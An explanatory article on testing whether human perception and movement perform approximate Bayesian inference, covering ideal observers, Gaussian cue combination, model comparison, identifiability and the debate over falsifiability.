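# Does the Human Brain Perform Approximate Bayesian Inference in Perception and Movement? How the Claim Is Tested

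## What it means to call perception and movement Bayesian

The Bayesian account of perception and movement is a theory in neuroscience and psychology that the brain estimates what is in the world around it from noisy signals, weighing them against what it already expects roughly as a rule of probability prescribes. The rule is named after Thomas Bayes, an English minister and mathematician whose essay on it appeared in 1763, two years after his death. Researchers have applied the account to locating a sound, reaching for a target, learning which of two options gives more reward, and feeling confident about a choice.

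The claim that perception and movement are Bayesian is about fast, mostly automatic processes, such as those involved in catching a ball, rather than conscious arithmetic. In its modest form, the claim is that the results of these processes come close to what the rules of probability would give. In its ambitious form, it is that the brain produces those results by computing with probabilities.

### Why the senses leave the question open

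The textbook *Bayesian models of perception and action* (Ma, Kording and Goldreich, 2022) distinguishes two reasons why a sensory signal doesn't determine what caused it. One is noise. If an experimenter plays the same sound from the same place many times, the listener's nervous system produces a slightly different signal each time, partly because neurons fire irregularly. The other is ambiguity, which would remain even without noise. The light that reaches the eye from a sheet of paper depends on both the paper's shade and how brightly it is lit, so dark paper in sunlight and white paper in a dim room can send the eye the same intensity of light. Similarly, a small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the retina.

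Motor commands are also noisy (Berniker and Kording, 2011), so the hand does not go exactly where the person intended. Vision and proprioception (the sense of where one's limbs are) then indicate only roughly where it ended up.

Several causes can fit the same signal, so the observer has to work backwards from the signal to its likely cause. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) describes vision as an inverse problem in which the image alone does not determine a unique percept. The viewer also needs prior assumptions, such as that the object is not facing the viewer at a very unusual angle. The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz had already described perception in the 1860s as an unconscious inference from past experience and present sensation.

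### Bayes' rule and the ideal observer

Write s for the state of the world (say, the direction of a sound) and x for the noisy measurement that the observer's senses deliver. Bayes' rule is

p(s | x) = p(x | s) × p(s) / p(x)

where the upright bar means "given". The term p(s) is the *prior*, the probability the observer gives to each state before the present evidence arrives. The term p(x | s) is the *likelihood*: how probable the present evidence would be under each possible state. Their product, after division by p(x) to make the total come to one, is the *posterior*, the probability of each state once the evidence is in.

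The prior and the likelihood affect an observer's conclusion separately. Suppose two people see a figure at the far end of the street that looks like a friend. The one who has arranged to meet the friend there will conclude that it probably is the friend, while the one who believes the friend is abroad will conclude that it probably is not. The image and the likelihood are the same for both observers, but their priors differ.

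People often confuse p(x | s) with p(s | x). Ma and colleagues give an example. Suppose that 1 person in 100,000 plays professional basketball, 1 in 100 is tall, and 95 percent of the professionals are tall. The probability that a tall person is a professional is then 0.95 × 0.00001 / 0.01 = 0.00095, or about 1 in 1,000. Someone who mistakes the likelihood, 95 percent, for this probability overestimates it by a factor of 1,000.

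A posterior assigns probabilities to many possible states of the world, but a person has to make a single response, such as pointing to a place or pressing a button. Choosing that response requires a *loss function*, which specifies how bad each response would be in each state of the world. The best response is the mean of the posterior if the loss is the squared error, and the most probable state if all errors are equally bad. In darts, the loss comes from the layout of the board. The best place to aim is the one that gives the highest average score, and it depends on how widely a player's throws scatter. According to Berniker and Kording, this reasoning predicts well where both amateurs and world-class players aim.

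*A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data* defines an *ideal observer* by a prior, a likelihood and a loss function. The ideal observer is a calculated benchmark. It chooses the response with the lowest expected loss given the noise, but the noise still causes it to make mistakes. Someone who applies Bayes' rule correctly to a mistaken prior is still Bayesian but performs worse than the ideal observer for that task.

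### The Gaussian case

Many experiments lean on a special case in which prior and likelihood are both Gaussian, or bell-shaped. Let the prior have mean μ and standard deviation (SD) σₚ, and let the measurement x equal the true state s plus noise with SD σₓ. To multiply two Gaussians one adds their exponents, so the logarithm of the posterior is

−½ [ (x − s)² / σₓ² + (s − μ)² / σₚ² ] + a constant.

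It is easier to continue in terms of *precision*, which is one over the variance: Jₓ = 1/σₓ² for the measurement and Jₚ = 1/σₚ² for the prior. The expression in brackets is a quadratic in s, and s² appears in it with the coefficient Jₓ + Jₚ. The posterior is therefore another Gaussian, with precision Jₓ + Jₚ. Its peak lies where the slope is zero, that is, where Jₓ(x − s) = Jₚ(s − μ). Solving for s gives

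estimate = w·x + (1 − w)·μ, with w = Jₓ / (Jₓ + Jₚ).

The best estimate is an average of the measurement and the prior mean, each weighted by its precision. Because the mean and peak of a Gaussian coincide, this estimate is best whether we penalize errors by their square or penalize all errors equally.

Now take a measurement 10 units from the prior mean, with a measurement SD of 1 and a prior SD of 2. The precisions are 1 and 0.25, which makes the weight 1/1.25 = 0.8. The estimate lies 8 units from the prior mean. The posterior precision is 1.25, so the posterior SD is 1/√1.25, about 0.89, which is smaller than the SD of either source alone. If the measurement becomes noisier while everything else stays put, the estimate slides toward the prior mean:

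| Measurement SD | Weight on measurement | Estimate | Posterior SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 9.4 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 1.79 |

In most experiments on perception and movement, the experimenter blurs a stimulus or adds noise to it, then checks whether people's reliance on what they already expect grows by the amount a Bayesian model predicts.

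Experimenters cannot see the posterior SD in such experiments, because it is inside the observer. They see the scatter of the observer's responses to one fixed stimulus. In the example, that scatter has an SD of w × σₓ = 0.8, which is close to the posterior SD but is a different quantity.

Second, the ideal observer's reports are biased toward the prior mean. Someone who reported the measurement itself would be right on average at every location, with a mean squared error of 1. The ideal observer's mean squared error is only 0.8, averaged over stimuli that follow the prior. A systematic bias in people's answers can therefore be a sign of good inference.

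The third is a limit of the formula, which keeps the weight at 0.8 however surprising the measurement is. Under these assumptions, a measurement 10 units from the prior mean is very unlikely, since it lies about 4.5 SDs away once prior spread and noise are combined. A sensible person might wonder whether the prior was wrong, and describing that doubt would take a different model.

The width of the likelihood is the *sensory uncertainty*, the spread of states compatible with a single noisy measurement. In the Gaussian case it equals the SD of the noise, which describes how measurements vary across many repeated trials. Sensory uncertainty, however, belongs to an observer on one trial, who has to know or guess how noisy the signal is.

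### Choosing between two alternatives

Experimenters often ask for a choice instead of an estimate, because a choice is quicker to give and easier to score. The terms used to describe these choices come from signal detection theory. Suppose a striped pattern tilts either 1° to the left or 1° to the right, and the observer must report which. The theory assumes that the decision rests on *internal evidence*, a noisy signal that here is the measurement x. Over many trials, the internal evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, one centred on −1° and one on +1°. The observer sets a *criterion*, or cutoff, and answers "right" whenever the evidence falls above it.

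If "right" is the signal, a *hit* is a "right" response to a right tilt, and a *false alarm* is a "right" response to a left tilt. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves divided by their common SD. With noise of 1°, d′ is 2/1 = 2. A criterion at 0° then gives 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms. An experimenter can recover d′ from these proportions by converting each into SD units of a standard bell curve and subtracting the second from the first, which gives 1 − (−1) = 2.

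Where should the criterion go? For two Gaussians with the same SD σ, a distance Δ apart, Bayes' rule gives

log posterior odds = log prior odds + (Δ/σ²) × (x − midpoint).

To be correct as often as possible, the observer answers "right" when this total is above zero, which puts the criterion at the midpoint minus (σ²/Δ) × log prior odds. If 80 percent of the patterns tilt right, the criterion moves to about −0.69°. The observer then answers "right" more readily, so hits rise to 95 percent and false alarms to 38 percent, but d′ is still 2 because the observer is no better at telling the tilts apart. Overall accuracy rises from 84 to 89 percent.

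The ideal criterion also depends on the noise, through the σ² in that formula. If the noise doubles to 2°, the ideal criterion moves out to about −2.8°, and with evidence this weak the observer should answer "right" almost every time. An observer with a fixed criterion would not make this adjustment. When the two tilts are equally common, however, the log prior odds are zero and the ideal criterion sits at the midpoint whatever the noise. A Bayesian and an observer who merely compares the evidence with a fixed boundary there would then make identical choices on every trial, so no amount of data from that experiment could distinguish them.

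The same model also covers confidence ratings. If people report which of two options they chose and whether their confidence is low, medium or high, there are six possible responses, and five criteria divide the axis into one region for each.

### Three levels of the claim

Researchers usually clarify what kind of claim "the brain is Bayesian" is by using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of explanation for information-processing systems. The *computational* level describes the problem the system solves, the *algorithmic* level describes the steps that solve it, and the *implementational* level describes the physical machinery, here neurons, that carries out those steps. In *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, Xue and Rahnev (2026) illustrate the levels with speech. Recognising a spoken word is the problem, weighting and combining acoustic features is the algorithm,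 and circuits in the auditory cortex are the implementation.

In the Gaussian example, the computational-level claim is that people's estimates come close to the precision-weighted average, because that is the best solution to the problem they face. The stronger, algorithmic-level claim is that the brain keeps track of a prior and of its own sensory uncertainty and combines the two. A person could satisfy the first claim without the second. In a task where the noise never changes, a habit of reporting 80 percent of the measured distance would produce the same answers, and someone with no representation of probability could learn that habit by trial and error.

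The implementational level is even further removed from the Bayesian model. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement x is an abstraction, since the brain receives the firing of many neurons rather than a single number. They add that many different neural arrangements could carry out the same Bayesian computation, so we can infer almost nothing about the wiring from a good fit to behaviour.

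Researchers do not always say which level they mean. Xue and Rahnev think this is one reason for the long dispute over whether the Bayesian claim is falsifiable. They also warn that when a model fits the data well, people are tempted to move from a claim at the first level to a claim at the second.

An exact posterior covers every possible state of the world, and the number of states multiplies with each additional unknown. If a change may or may not have happened at each of 30 moments, there are more than a billion possible histories to weigh. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (Haefner, Savin and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls exact inference intractable in general. The claim worth testing is that the brain approximates the posterior, by drawing samples or by some other method.

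Claiming that the brain only approximates Bayesian inference makes the theory more believable and harder to test, because a small departure from the ideal no longer refutes it. The case for the theory therefore depends largely on whether a Bayesian model predicts behaviour better than rival models.

### Scoring a model against people's choices

Researchers compare such models by scoring how well each one predicts people's responses. A model gives a probability to each response a person might make on a trial, and its *log-likelihood* is the sum, over all trials, of the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual response. (This differs from the observer's likelihood, which concerns the world, because the experimenter uses it to infer facts about the person.) In a made-up data set of 15 estimates, Ma and colleagues fit one model in which the observer reports the measurement and another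 in which the observer also uses a prior. The best log-likelihoods are −40.0 and −13.2, respectively. The gap of 26.8 means that the second model makes the observed responses e^26.8, or more than 400 billion, times as probable. But the second model has two adjustable parameters and the first has one, and extra parameters improve a fit even when they capture nothing real. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) correct for this. Both start from −2 times the log-likelihood, so lower is better. AIC then adds 2 for every parameter, and BIC adds the natural logarithm of the number of trials, which is the larger penalty when there are eight or more trials. Here the model with a prior leads by about 52 points on AIC and 51 on BIC. *Cross-validation* tests the models more directly. Researchers fit each model to most of the data, score it on the part left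 out, and repeat until every part has been left out once. Ma and colleagues call a difference of more than about 10 points on the AIC or BIC scale substantial and more than about 20 large, though they admit that any such labels are arbitrary. Scores add up over trials, so a small advantage per trial can produce a large difference in a long experiment. For example, 0.01 log units on each of 5,000 trials comes to 100 points on the AIC or BIC scale. The scores also only rank the models against each other, so researchers should plot the best model's predictions against the data to check that it fits well.

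### Perception and deliberate reasoning

Calling perception and movement Bayesian does not imply that people handle probabilities well when they stop and think, and often they don't. Someone who hears that 95 percent of basketball professionals are tall, and concludes that a tall stranger is probably a professional, has ignored that only 1 person in 100,000 is one. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. This error, the gambler's fallacy and many other biases can seem to refute the idea of a Bayesian brain.

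Evidence of reasoning biases bears on a different claim, though. The experiments on perception and movement concern processes that take a fraction of a second and that people cannot describe, and natural selection has had far longer to tune those processes than to tune the skill of answering word problems. Ma and colleagues find this evolutionary explanation plausible but think the contrast between perception and reasoning is less sharp than it looks. Participants in studies of reasoning biases are typically given explicit probabilities, and some of the biases shrink or disappear when the experimenter restates the numbers as frequencies. These participants also tend to give only one answer each, scored as right or wrong, which is little evidence of how they reached it, whereas participants in a perception experiment each give hundreds of graded responses.

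A fairer comparison would give people the same problem in words and as a perceptual or movement task, but few studies have done this. Ma and colleagues cite one by Stephanie Chen and her collaborators, in which the best response required averaging over the categories an object might belong to. People failed to do this when they answered in words, but did when they had to catch the object. Ma and colleagues also describe a rapid pointing task designed as the movement equivalent of a lottery. People came close to the ideal in the pointing task, although they choose poorly in the lottery itself. This evidence suggests that a person's wrong answers to word problems don't reliably show how that person sees or moves.

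## Stating the claim so that results could refute it

Every Bayesian model of behaviour contains a prior, a likelihood and a loss function, and experimenters cannot observe any of them directly. When a model fits badly, the modeller can conclude that people are not Bayesian in that task, or can change one of the three parts and fit the model again. Critics complain that modellers nearly always change a part. How serious this is depends on how much the parts can change without changing the behaviour the model predicts.

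### How one assumption can stand in for another

The Gaussian observer with a measurement SD of 1 and a prior SD of 2 gives the measurement a weight of 0.8. An observer with noisier senses (a measurement SD of 2) and vaguer expectations (a prior SD of 4) has precisions of 0.25 and 0.0625, so the weight is 0.25/0.3125, which is also 0.8. If an object lies 10 units from the prior mean, both observers place it 8 units from that mean on average, and their average estimates agree at every other location too. An experimenter who looks only at average bias can therefore defend a wide range of priors, as long as the assumed noise scales in proportion to the prior SD.

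These two observers differ in how much their answers scatter from trial to trial. This scatter equals the weight times the measurement SD, so it is 0.8 for the observer with the sharper senses and 1.6 for the other. The experimenter can use the bias and the scatter together to solve for both SDs.

That works only if all the scatter comes from the senses. Suppose the sharper observer has an unsteady hand, which adds noise with an SD of about 1.39. Variances add (0.64 + 1.92 = 2.56), so this observer's answers also have an SD of 1.6, and the two observers are again indistinguishable. If a modeller lets the hand's noise vary freely, the scatter no longer helps to tell them apart. The modeller can avoid this by measuring the hand's noise separately, for instance by having people point at a target they can see clearly.

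Similarly, changing the assumed loss function can have the same effect on predicted answers as changing the prior. Suppose a person's answers all lie 1 unit further right than the model predicts. The person's prior mean may be 5 units further right than the experimenter assumed, which shifts the answers by only 1 unit because the prior has a weight of 0.2. Or the person may treat an error to the left as about 6.6 times as bad as an equal error to the right, and so answer further right. Both explanations fit exactly. The experimenter can distinguish them by doubling the measurement SD, because the displaced prior then predicts a shift of 2.5 units and the lopsided loss predicts 1.6.

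In a choice between two alternatives, though, changing the noise doesn't always show whether a bias comes from the observer's prior or from how much they mind each kind of error. An observer who wants to minimize expected loss adds the logarithm of the loss ratio to the log prior odds. At any noise level, someone who believes that right tilts are four times as common as left ones will therefore set the same criterion as someone who minds missing a right tilt four times as much as missing a left one, and their choices can't distinguish them. The experimenter has to find out some other way, or control both the frequencies and the payoffs and check that people have learned them.

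Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, call this an intrinsic degeneracy of the Bayesian framework and warn that researchers trust such models to recover hidden priors and loss functions. Later work is more optimistic. *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision* reports theoretical results that guarantee recovery in principle under broad conditions, for both estimates and two-way choices, and *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* also disputes the pessimistic view. Both views seem partly right from the numbers above, because bias alone cannot separate the model's components, but bias, scatter and several noise levels together often can. Recovering those components, however, assumes that the observer is Bayesian. Fitting the model to an observer who habitually reports 80 percent of the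 measured distance would also yield a sensible "prior".

### What the complete class theorem allows

Discussions of this problem often cite the *complete class theorem*, a statistical result that goes back to Abraham Wald in the 1940s. A decision rule assigns a response to every possible measurement. It is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. As *On Experiments* (2025) states the theorem, a rule is admissible if and only if some prior makes it the Bayesian choice. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) lists the technical conditions, which include a convex loss function (the loss for an answer midway between two others is never more than the average of their losses) and a compact (roughly, bounded) set of possible decisions. The proof treats the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the state of the world, and the opponent's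 best way of randomizing serves as the prior.

So almost any sensible rule is optimal under some prior. In the tilt task, always answering "right" is optimal if the prior probability of a right tilt is 1, and a criterion at −0.69° is optimal if that probability is 80 percent.

However, the theorem does not cover every decision rule. Someone who ignores the pattern and flips a coin is right half the time for either tilt, while someone with a criterion at 0° is right 84 percent of the time for either tilt, so no prior can make the coin optimal. Under squared error, no prior can make it optimal to report 120 percent of every measured distance either. If the measurement SD is 1, the average loss is at least 1.44 wherever the object is, compared with 1 for reporting the measurement itself. Some statements of the theorem leave out this restriction. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange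 things* (2022) applies it to any pair of behaviours and preferences, and Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, apply it to any decision rule. Both claims are too strong when the noise and the loss are held fixed.

In practice modellers don't hold the prior, likelihood and losses fixed, which makes the claim hard to refute. Rahnev and Denison describe an observer who closes her eyes and answers at random. Her likelihood is uninformative, and given that likelihood her decision rule is optimal. *Is everyone Bayes?* (2011) sketches a proof that all behaviour is consistent with Bayesian rationality if there are no constraints on prior beliefs, likelihood and utilities (the reverse of losses).

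Something like the 120-percent case has occurred. Rahnev and Denison review experiments in which people's estimates move away from values they have just seen or see often, whereas the prior in the Gaussian example pulls estimates toward itself. Researchers explained these findings by changing the likelihood. They argued that if a sensory system adapts to be most sensitive around recent values, it will skew new measurements away from those values. This explanation may well be correct, and it leads to further predictions about sensitivity. Still, these researchers kept the Bayesian account even though the effect was in the wrong direction.

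The claim that some prior makes a given behaviour optimal is therefore hardly empirical. It gains empirical content when it specifies the prior, the noise and the loss.

### The dispute of 2011 and 2012

The psychologists Matthew Jones and Bradley Love brought the complaint to wide attention in 2011, when they attacked what they called Bayesian Fundamentalism, the view that one can explain cognition from the problem and its best solution alone, without studying mechanisms. According to Hahn's (2014) summary in *The Bayesian boom*, they found the models badly under-constrained because modellers seldom measured the environment or the mental processes involved. Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that nobody held this view, and that Bayesian researchers do study algorithms, attend to the structure of the environment and compare models rigorously. That is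 a reasonable defence of the researchers' intentions, but the charge about constraints can only be answered by examining each model separately.

In *Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis (2012) argued that modellers can alter priors, likelihoods and utilities in so many arbitrary ways that the models are unfalsifiable, and that Bayesian theories rarely predict data better than simpler ones. They also objected to starting from what the mind ought to do, since many constraints on the mind come from biology and have nothing to do with the task. The title refers to Rudyard Kipling's tales, which invent explanations for animals' features, such as the leopard's spots.

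In *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, Zednik and Jäkel illustrate the worry about flexibility with a sorting task. Participants sort bars into a short category (mean 10 cm, SD 1 cm) and an equally common long category (mean 12 cm, SD 1 cm). The ideal boundary is 11 cm. If a participant puts it at 11.5 cm, that would be ideal for an observer who sees lengths exactly if 73 percent of bars were short. A modeller might say that short objects are more common in everyday life, or that the participant mistakenly believes so. Or the participant may be left-handed and find the left-hand button, which means "short", easier to press. Each explanation has one adjustable number and the data consist of one number, so each fits perfectly. Zednik and Jäkel defend Bayesian modelling, but they acknowledge that no accepted standard determines which adjustment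 to make when. Some of these explanations are easier to check than others. One group of researchers, for example, explained several illusions of space using a prior they obtained by measuring the distances of objects in everyday scenes with a laser scanner, independently of the behaviour it was meant to explain.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues gave the main reply to the charge of unfalsifiability in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*. They distinguish a model, which makes specific assumptions about a specific phenomenon, from a framework, which is a set of tools for building models. Models are falsifiable, but frameworks, like the germ theory of disease or evolution by natural selection, are not.

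There is good evidence that rival models can outperform Bayesian ones. Hahn discusses the psychologist John Anderson's Bayesian model of how people group unlabelled objects. The model's behaviour varies dramatically with one free parameter, but other researchers tested it across values of that parameter, and rival models did better. In perception, *The role of sensory uncertainty in simple contour integration* compared two models of how people judge whether line segments line up, and a simple linear rule did better than a Bayesian model. Hahn distinguishes flexible theories such as Anderson's, which make exact predictions once someone sets their parameters, from vague theories, whose predictions nobody can specify.

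This refutes the strongest version of the charge, that no Bayesian model can ever fail. But the framework itself is still hard to reject. By Griffiths and colleagues' own account, a framework fails only by being unproductive, when its models keep needing repairs and yield few new predictions that hold up, and they don't say how many repairs are too many.

Griffiths and colleagues also deny that Bayesian models are unusually flexible. Someone who builds a neural network chooses its architecture, learning algorithm, starting state and training examples, usually with less justification. For example, they say, modellers of word recognition often use the logarithm of a word's frequency because it fits the data, whereas a Bayesian model of reading derives the effect by treating word frequency as the prior. Bowers and Davis reply in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* that they never said Bayesian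 models had more freedom, only that people wrongly think they have less. They add that the reading model's creator had allowed its prior to include other factors, such as the age at which people learn a word, if the data demanded it. Their criticism seems to me to survive the comparison with neural networks, because showing that rival models are equally flexible does not support a particular prior. Hahn's examples of Bayesian models with no free parameters are a better reply, but they come mostly from tasks where the experimenter supplies the probabilities, such as 1960s studies in which people drew coloured poker chips from bags of known composition. In perception, the noise is inside the observer, so researchers have to estimate it.

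The two sides also disagree about how often Bayesian models have been tested against serious rivals. Griffiths and colleagues list several comparisons, including one in 2011 against seven non-Bayesian alternatives. Bowers and Davis say that such comparisons are rare and that the rivals are often straw men. Counting comparisons would not settle this, because their value depends on the quality of the rivals. Bowers and Davis's best example is probability matching, the habit of choosing each option about as often as it turns out to be correct. One group had explained it as nearly optimal for people who are looking for patterns in the sequence. Bowers and Davis note that a simple adaptive network, which is not optimal, produces the same habit. Without a comparison against that network, the good fit of the near-optimality explanation was no reason to prefer it.

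Griffiths and colleagues compare a Bayesian model to the theory of aerodynamics, which helps explain how birds fly without describing muscle or bone. A correct account of the muscles should predict flight better, so a Bayesian model at the computational level could predict behavior less well than a mechanistic model and still be correct. This makes the Bayesian claim harder to refute, but it also means that a good fit is not evidence of how the brain gets its answers. Bowers and Davis suspect that such a modest claim would have caused far less excitement, and they point to the many papers with claims of optimal performance in their titles. They would welcome a Bayesian analysis that predicted something new that existing rival models missed. Griffiths and colleagues also name new predictions as the test of a framework, so the two sides agree more about what would settle the matter than their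 tone suggests.

### Claims of different strength

Part of the trouble is that "people are Bayesian" can mean at least four things, and each of them fails in a different way.

The claim can mean that people behave optimally, with a prior equal to the frequencies the experimenter used and a loss equal to the payoffs. Any reliable departure from optimal behaviour counts against this version of the claim, and such departures are common. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed data from 17 people who judged whether a striped pattern was tilted clockwise or counterclockwise, in four sessions of 480 trials each. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the person favoured one answer significantly more than an unbiased observer would, and these biases persisted from day to day. When some people favour clockwise and others counterclockwise, the group average can look optimal even though hardly anyone in the group is.

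A weaker claim is that behaviour is Bayesian but based on wrong assumptions. The participant who puts the boundary at 11.5 cm might be an example. Refuting this claim takes several conditions, because a mistaken prior that explains one must also explain the others. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* also allows errors after the posterior is computed. All its model observers apply Bayes' rule, but they differ in whether they choose the best response, act on a noisy posterior, or choose each response with its posterior probability. They also differ in whether they have sensory noise, a noisy estimate of the prior, or occasional lapses. Combining these options gives 24 observers, which the paper compares to try to locate the source of people's errors.

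It might also be that the brain uses its uncertainty without applying Bayes' rule. Imagine someone who relies less on the measurement as it gets noisier, according to the rule weight = 1 − 0.2 × measurement SD. With a prior SD of 2, the results are close to the Bayesian ones:

| Measurement SD | Bayesian weight | Weight under the straight-line rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
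| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If people followed the straight-line rule, an experimenter who tested only SDs of 1 and 4 would see them shift toward the prior by exactly the Bayesian amount, and might conclude that they combine probabilities, even though the rule contains none. Researchers call it *model mimicry* when two models that work differently produce the same or nearly the same behaviour in the conditions tested.

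The remaining claim is that the algorithm itself applies Bayes' rule. This claim neither implies optimal behaviour nor follows from it, because a person can apply the rule to a bad prior and do badly, or reach ideal answers by habit.

### The explicit-Bayes hypothesis

Xue and Rahnev have turned this last claim into a hypothesis to test, the *explicit-Bayes hypothesis*, which holds that cognitive algorithms explicitly use Bayes' rule. A model counts as explicit-Bayes if it applies the rule somewhere, even if its priors don't match the environment or its beliefs about rewards are mistaken. They chose this criterion because nearly every model would meet the alternatives, such as representing uncertainty or being rational in some sense.

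The criterion excludes some models that their makers regard as Bayesian. These include certain sampling models, which reach an answer by drawing possible states of the world at random; some models of amortized inference, in which a system learns to go directly from input to answer instead of calculating afresh each time; and some predictive-coding models, in which a network adjusts its estimate until its predictions match the incoming signal. Xue and Rahnev accept that all of these can be Bayesian at the computational level. They say the same of simple heuristics such as using only the most informative clue, which other researchers have shown to be equivalent to Bayesian inference with extreme priors.

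Researchers test the claim by comparing how well a stated set of models fits people's responses. If people sort a briefly flashed stimulus into category A or B, an explicit-Bayes model computes the posterior from the prior and the likelihood of the internal evidence under each category. A rival model compares the strength of the evidence with a threshold. The result applies only to that task, and if the two models make identical predictions, the hypothesis stays undecided until someone collects data that can distinguish them.

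Whether results could refute the claim therefore depends largely on the task. Memory for real events allows too many possible models, and judging the tilt of patterns at a single fixed contrast may allow too little variation to distinguish even a few. Xue and Rahnev propose a tilt task with Gabor patches (striped patterns that fade out at the edges) that uses every combination of four priors, four reward structures and four contrasts, for 64 conditions in all.

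Bayes' rule predicts the ideal criterion in all 64 conditions from a handful of quantities, most of which the experimenter sets. In the earlier example, with noise of 1° and right tilts four times as common, the criterion was about −0.69°. If a correct "right" answer also pays four times as much, the criterion moves to −1.39°. Doubling the noise then moves it to about −5.5°, whereas a rival observer who shifts the criterion in proportion to the SD would move it only to about −2.8°. In practice, milder odds would be better, because with a criterion at −5.5° the ideal observer answers "right" to nearly 99 percent of left tilts, and answers that hardly vary provide little information.

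Even if the Bayesian model clearly predicted the results best, one alternative explanation would remain. Over thousands of trials with feedback, a person might learn a separate criterion for each condition and never compute a posterior. To rule this out, the experimenter can test combinations of prior, reward and contrast that the person has never practised.

Griffiths and colleagues suspected in 2012 that nobody believed anything like the explicit-Bayes hypothesis. They argued that an algorithm can approximate Bayesian inference without containing anything Bayesian. For example, a person could store past events in memory and recall those most similar to the present one. The stored events would act like samples from the prior, and similarity would act like the likelihood. If Griffiths and colleagues are right about what other researchers believe, refuting the hypothesis would not refute a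 view that anyone holds. But many researchers do go from a model's good fit to a claim about the algorithm, and the hypothesis states that claim in a form that results could refute. Xue and Rahnev say that if the hypothesis failed repeatedly, computational-level models would remain intact as descriptions of the ideal, and only reading them as descriptions of what the brain does would be ruled out. They think confidence reports are especially promising for testing the hypothesis, and that early comparisons using such reports go against it.

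### Observer models instead of optimality

Rahnev and Denison want researchers to stop asking whether people are optimal. They review eight kinds of perceptual task and find departures from the standard ideal observer in all of them, but their deeper objection is that "optimal" has no meaning until its assumptions are specified. People may reasonably try to avoid the worst outcome instead of minimizing the average loss, or they may want to save time and effort or avoid boredom. It is also unclear whose prior should count, since it seems harsh to hold people to the frequencies the experimenter chose if their expectations come from a lifetime of experience. And if only the decision rule is judged, an observer who keeps her eyes shut could still count as optimal.

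They propose replacing ideal observers with *observer models*. The researcher writes down what information the person uses, then the likelihood, prior, cost function and decision rule, with alternatives wherever more than one is plausible. All four components get equal scrutiny, and the decision rule need not be optimal. The result is a hypothesis about a component, which further experiments must test.

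Their example is the perception of speed. A slowly moving pattern looks slower at low contrast. A well-known Bayesian explanation is that most things in the world stand still, so people have a prior for slow speeds and rely on it when the image is faint. One group used people's judgements to infer the shape of this prior, and others tested faster motion. At high speeds, low contrast sometimes made the pattern look faster than it was, which a prior for slow speeds does not predict. Researchers discovered this problem only because they treated the prior as a claim about people that might be false, rather than calling the illusion optimal and stopping there.

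The proposal's drawback is that it gives researchers one more thing to adjust. An ideal observer's decision rule is fixed once the other parts of the model are specified, but the proposal lets the rule vary too. Observer models are therefore more flexible than ideal ones unless independent evidence constrains their parts, and in that sense a researcher who abandons optimality needs good measurements even more than one who keeps it. Rahnev and Denison rely on follow-up experiments for this evidence, and they agree that comparing people with the optimum is useful within a specific model.

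### Designing a test that could fail

The most valuable of those measurements is usually the observer's noise. If a researcher estimates it from the same answers that the models are supposed to explain, each model will be fitted with the noise level that suits it best. *The role of sensory uncertainty in simple contour integration* also estimated noise from a separate task, in which people judged height. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* gives a reason to do this. An earlier study had found that adding noise at the decision stage barely improved the fit, but it had let the sensory noise take any value, so the sensory noise could have accounted for errors that arose later.

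Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu avoided the circularity in *Beyond Suboptimality*. People saw 49 circles in four colours, 16 in the dominant colour and 11 in each of the others, and then chose the most common colour from either all four or just two. In the three rival models, people retained evidence about all four colours, the top two, or only the top one. All three models predict the same answer when there are four options, so the researchers could estimate the strength of the sensory evidence from those trials and use the same estimate for the two-option trials, where the models disagree.

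Their results also give a reason not to generalize from one task, since people may discard information they don't need even when they are able to keep it. In the first experiment, with 30 students, the model that retained only the top colour fitted best, but in the standard version of the task its average leads were only 0.85 and 2.15 AIC points, too small to matter. Two further experiments made it harder to succeed without information about the other colours. The model that kept the top two colours fitted best in one, and the model that kept all four fitted best in the other.

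Researchers should specify the prior before they collect the data. They can impose one by making some stimuli more common, or measure one in the environment, as the laser-scanner study did. Participants have to learn an imposed prior, so the experiment should include practice and a check on what they learned. If researchers have to infer the prior from behaviour, it should at least predict behaviour in another task without further adjustment.

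Then the researcher needs a plausible rival model and conditions where its predictions differ from the Bayesian model's. The straight-line rule is a fair comparison because it also shifts toward the prior as noise grows. The two can't be distinguished at measurement SDs of 1 and 4. At an SD of 2, with an object 10 units from the prior mean, the Bayesian observer answers 5 on average and the straight-line observer answers 6. This difference can shrink when both models' parameters are free to vary. For example, the straight line that best fits the Bayesian weights at SDs of 1, 2 and 4 misses the Bayesian answer by only about 0.6 units at an SD of 2.

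For this reason, researchers compare the models on simulated data before they test people. In *model recovery*, they generate data from each model in turn, fit all the models to each data set, and count how often the model that produced the data wins. With SDs of 1 and 4 only, the Bayesian and straight-line observers above produce identical data, so chance determines which model wins. If the experimenter adds trials at an SD of 2 and keeps both models' parameters fixed, data from the Bayesian observer favour the Bayesian model by about 0.75 AIC points per trial on average. About 27 such trials would produce a difference of 20 points. In *parameter recovery*, researchers simulate an observer with a known prior and known noise and check whether the fit returns them. The course book *Bayesian Models of Cognition* recommends doing this before model comparison, as part of an answer to the charge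 that Bayesian models can explain anything.

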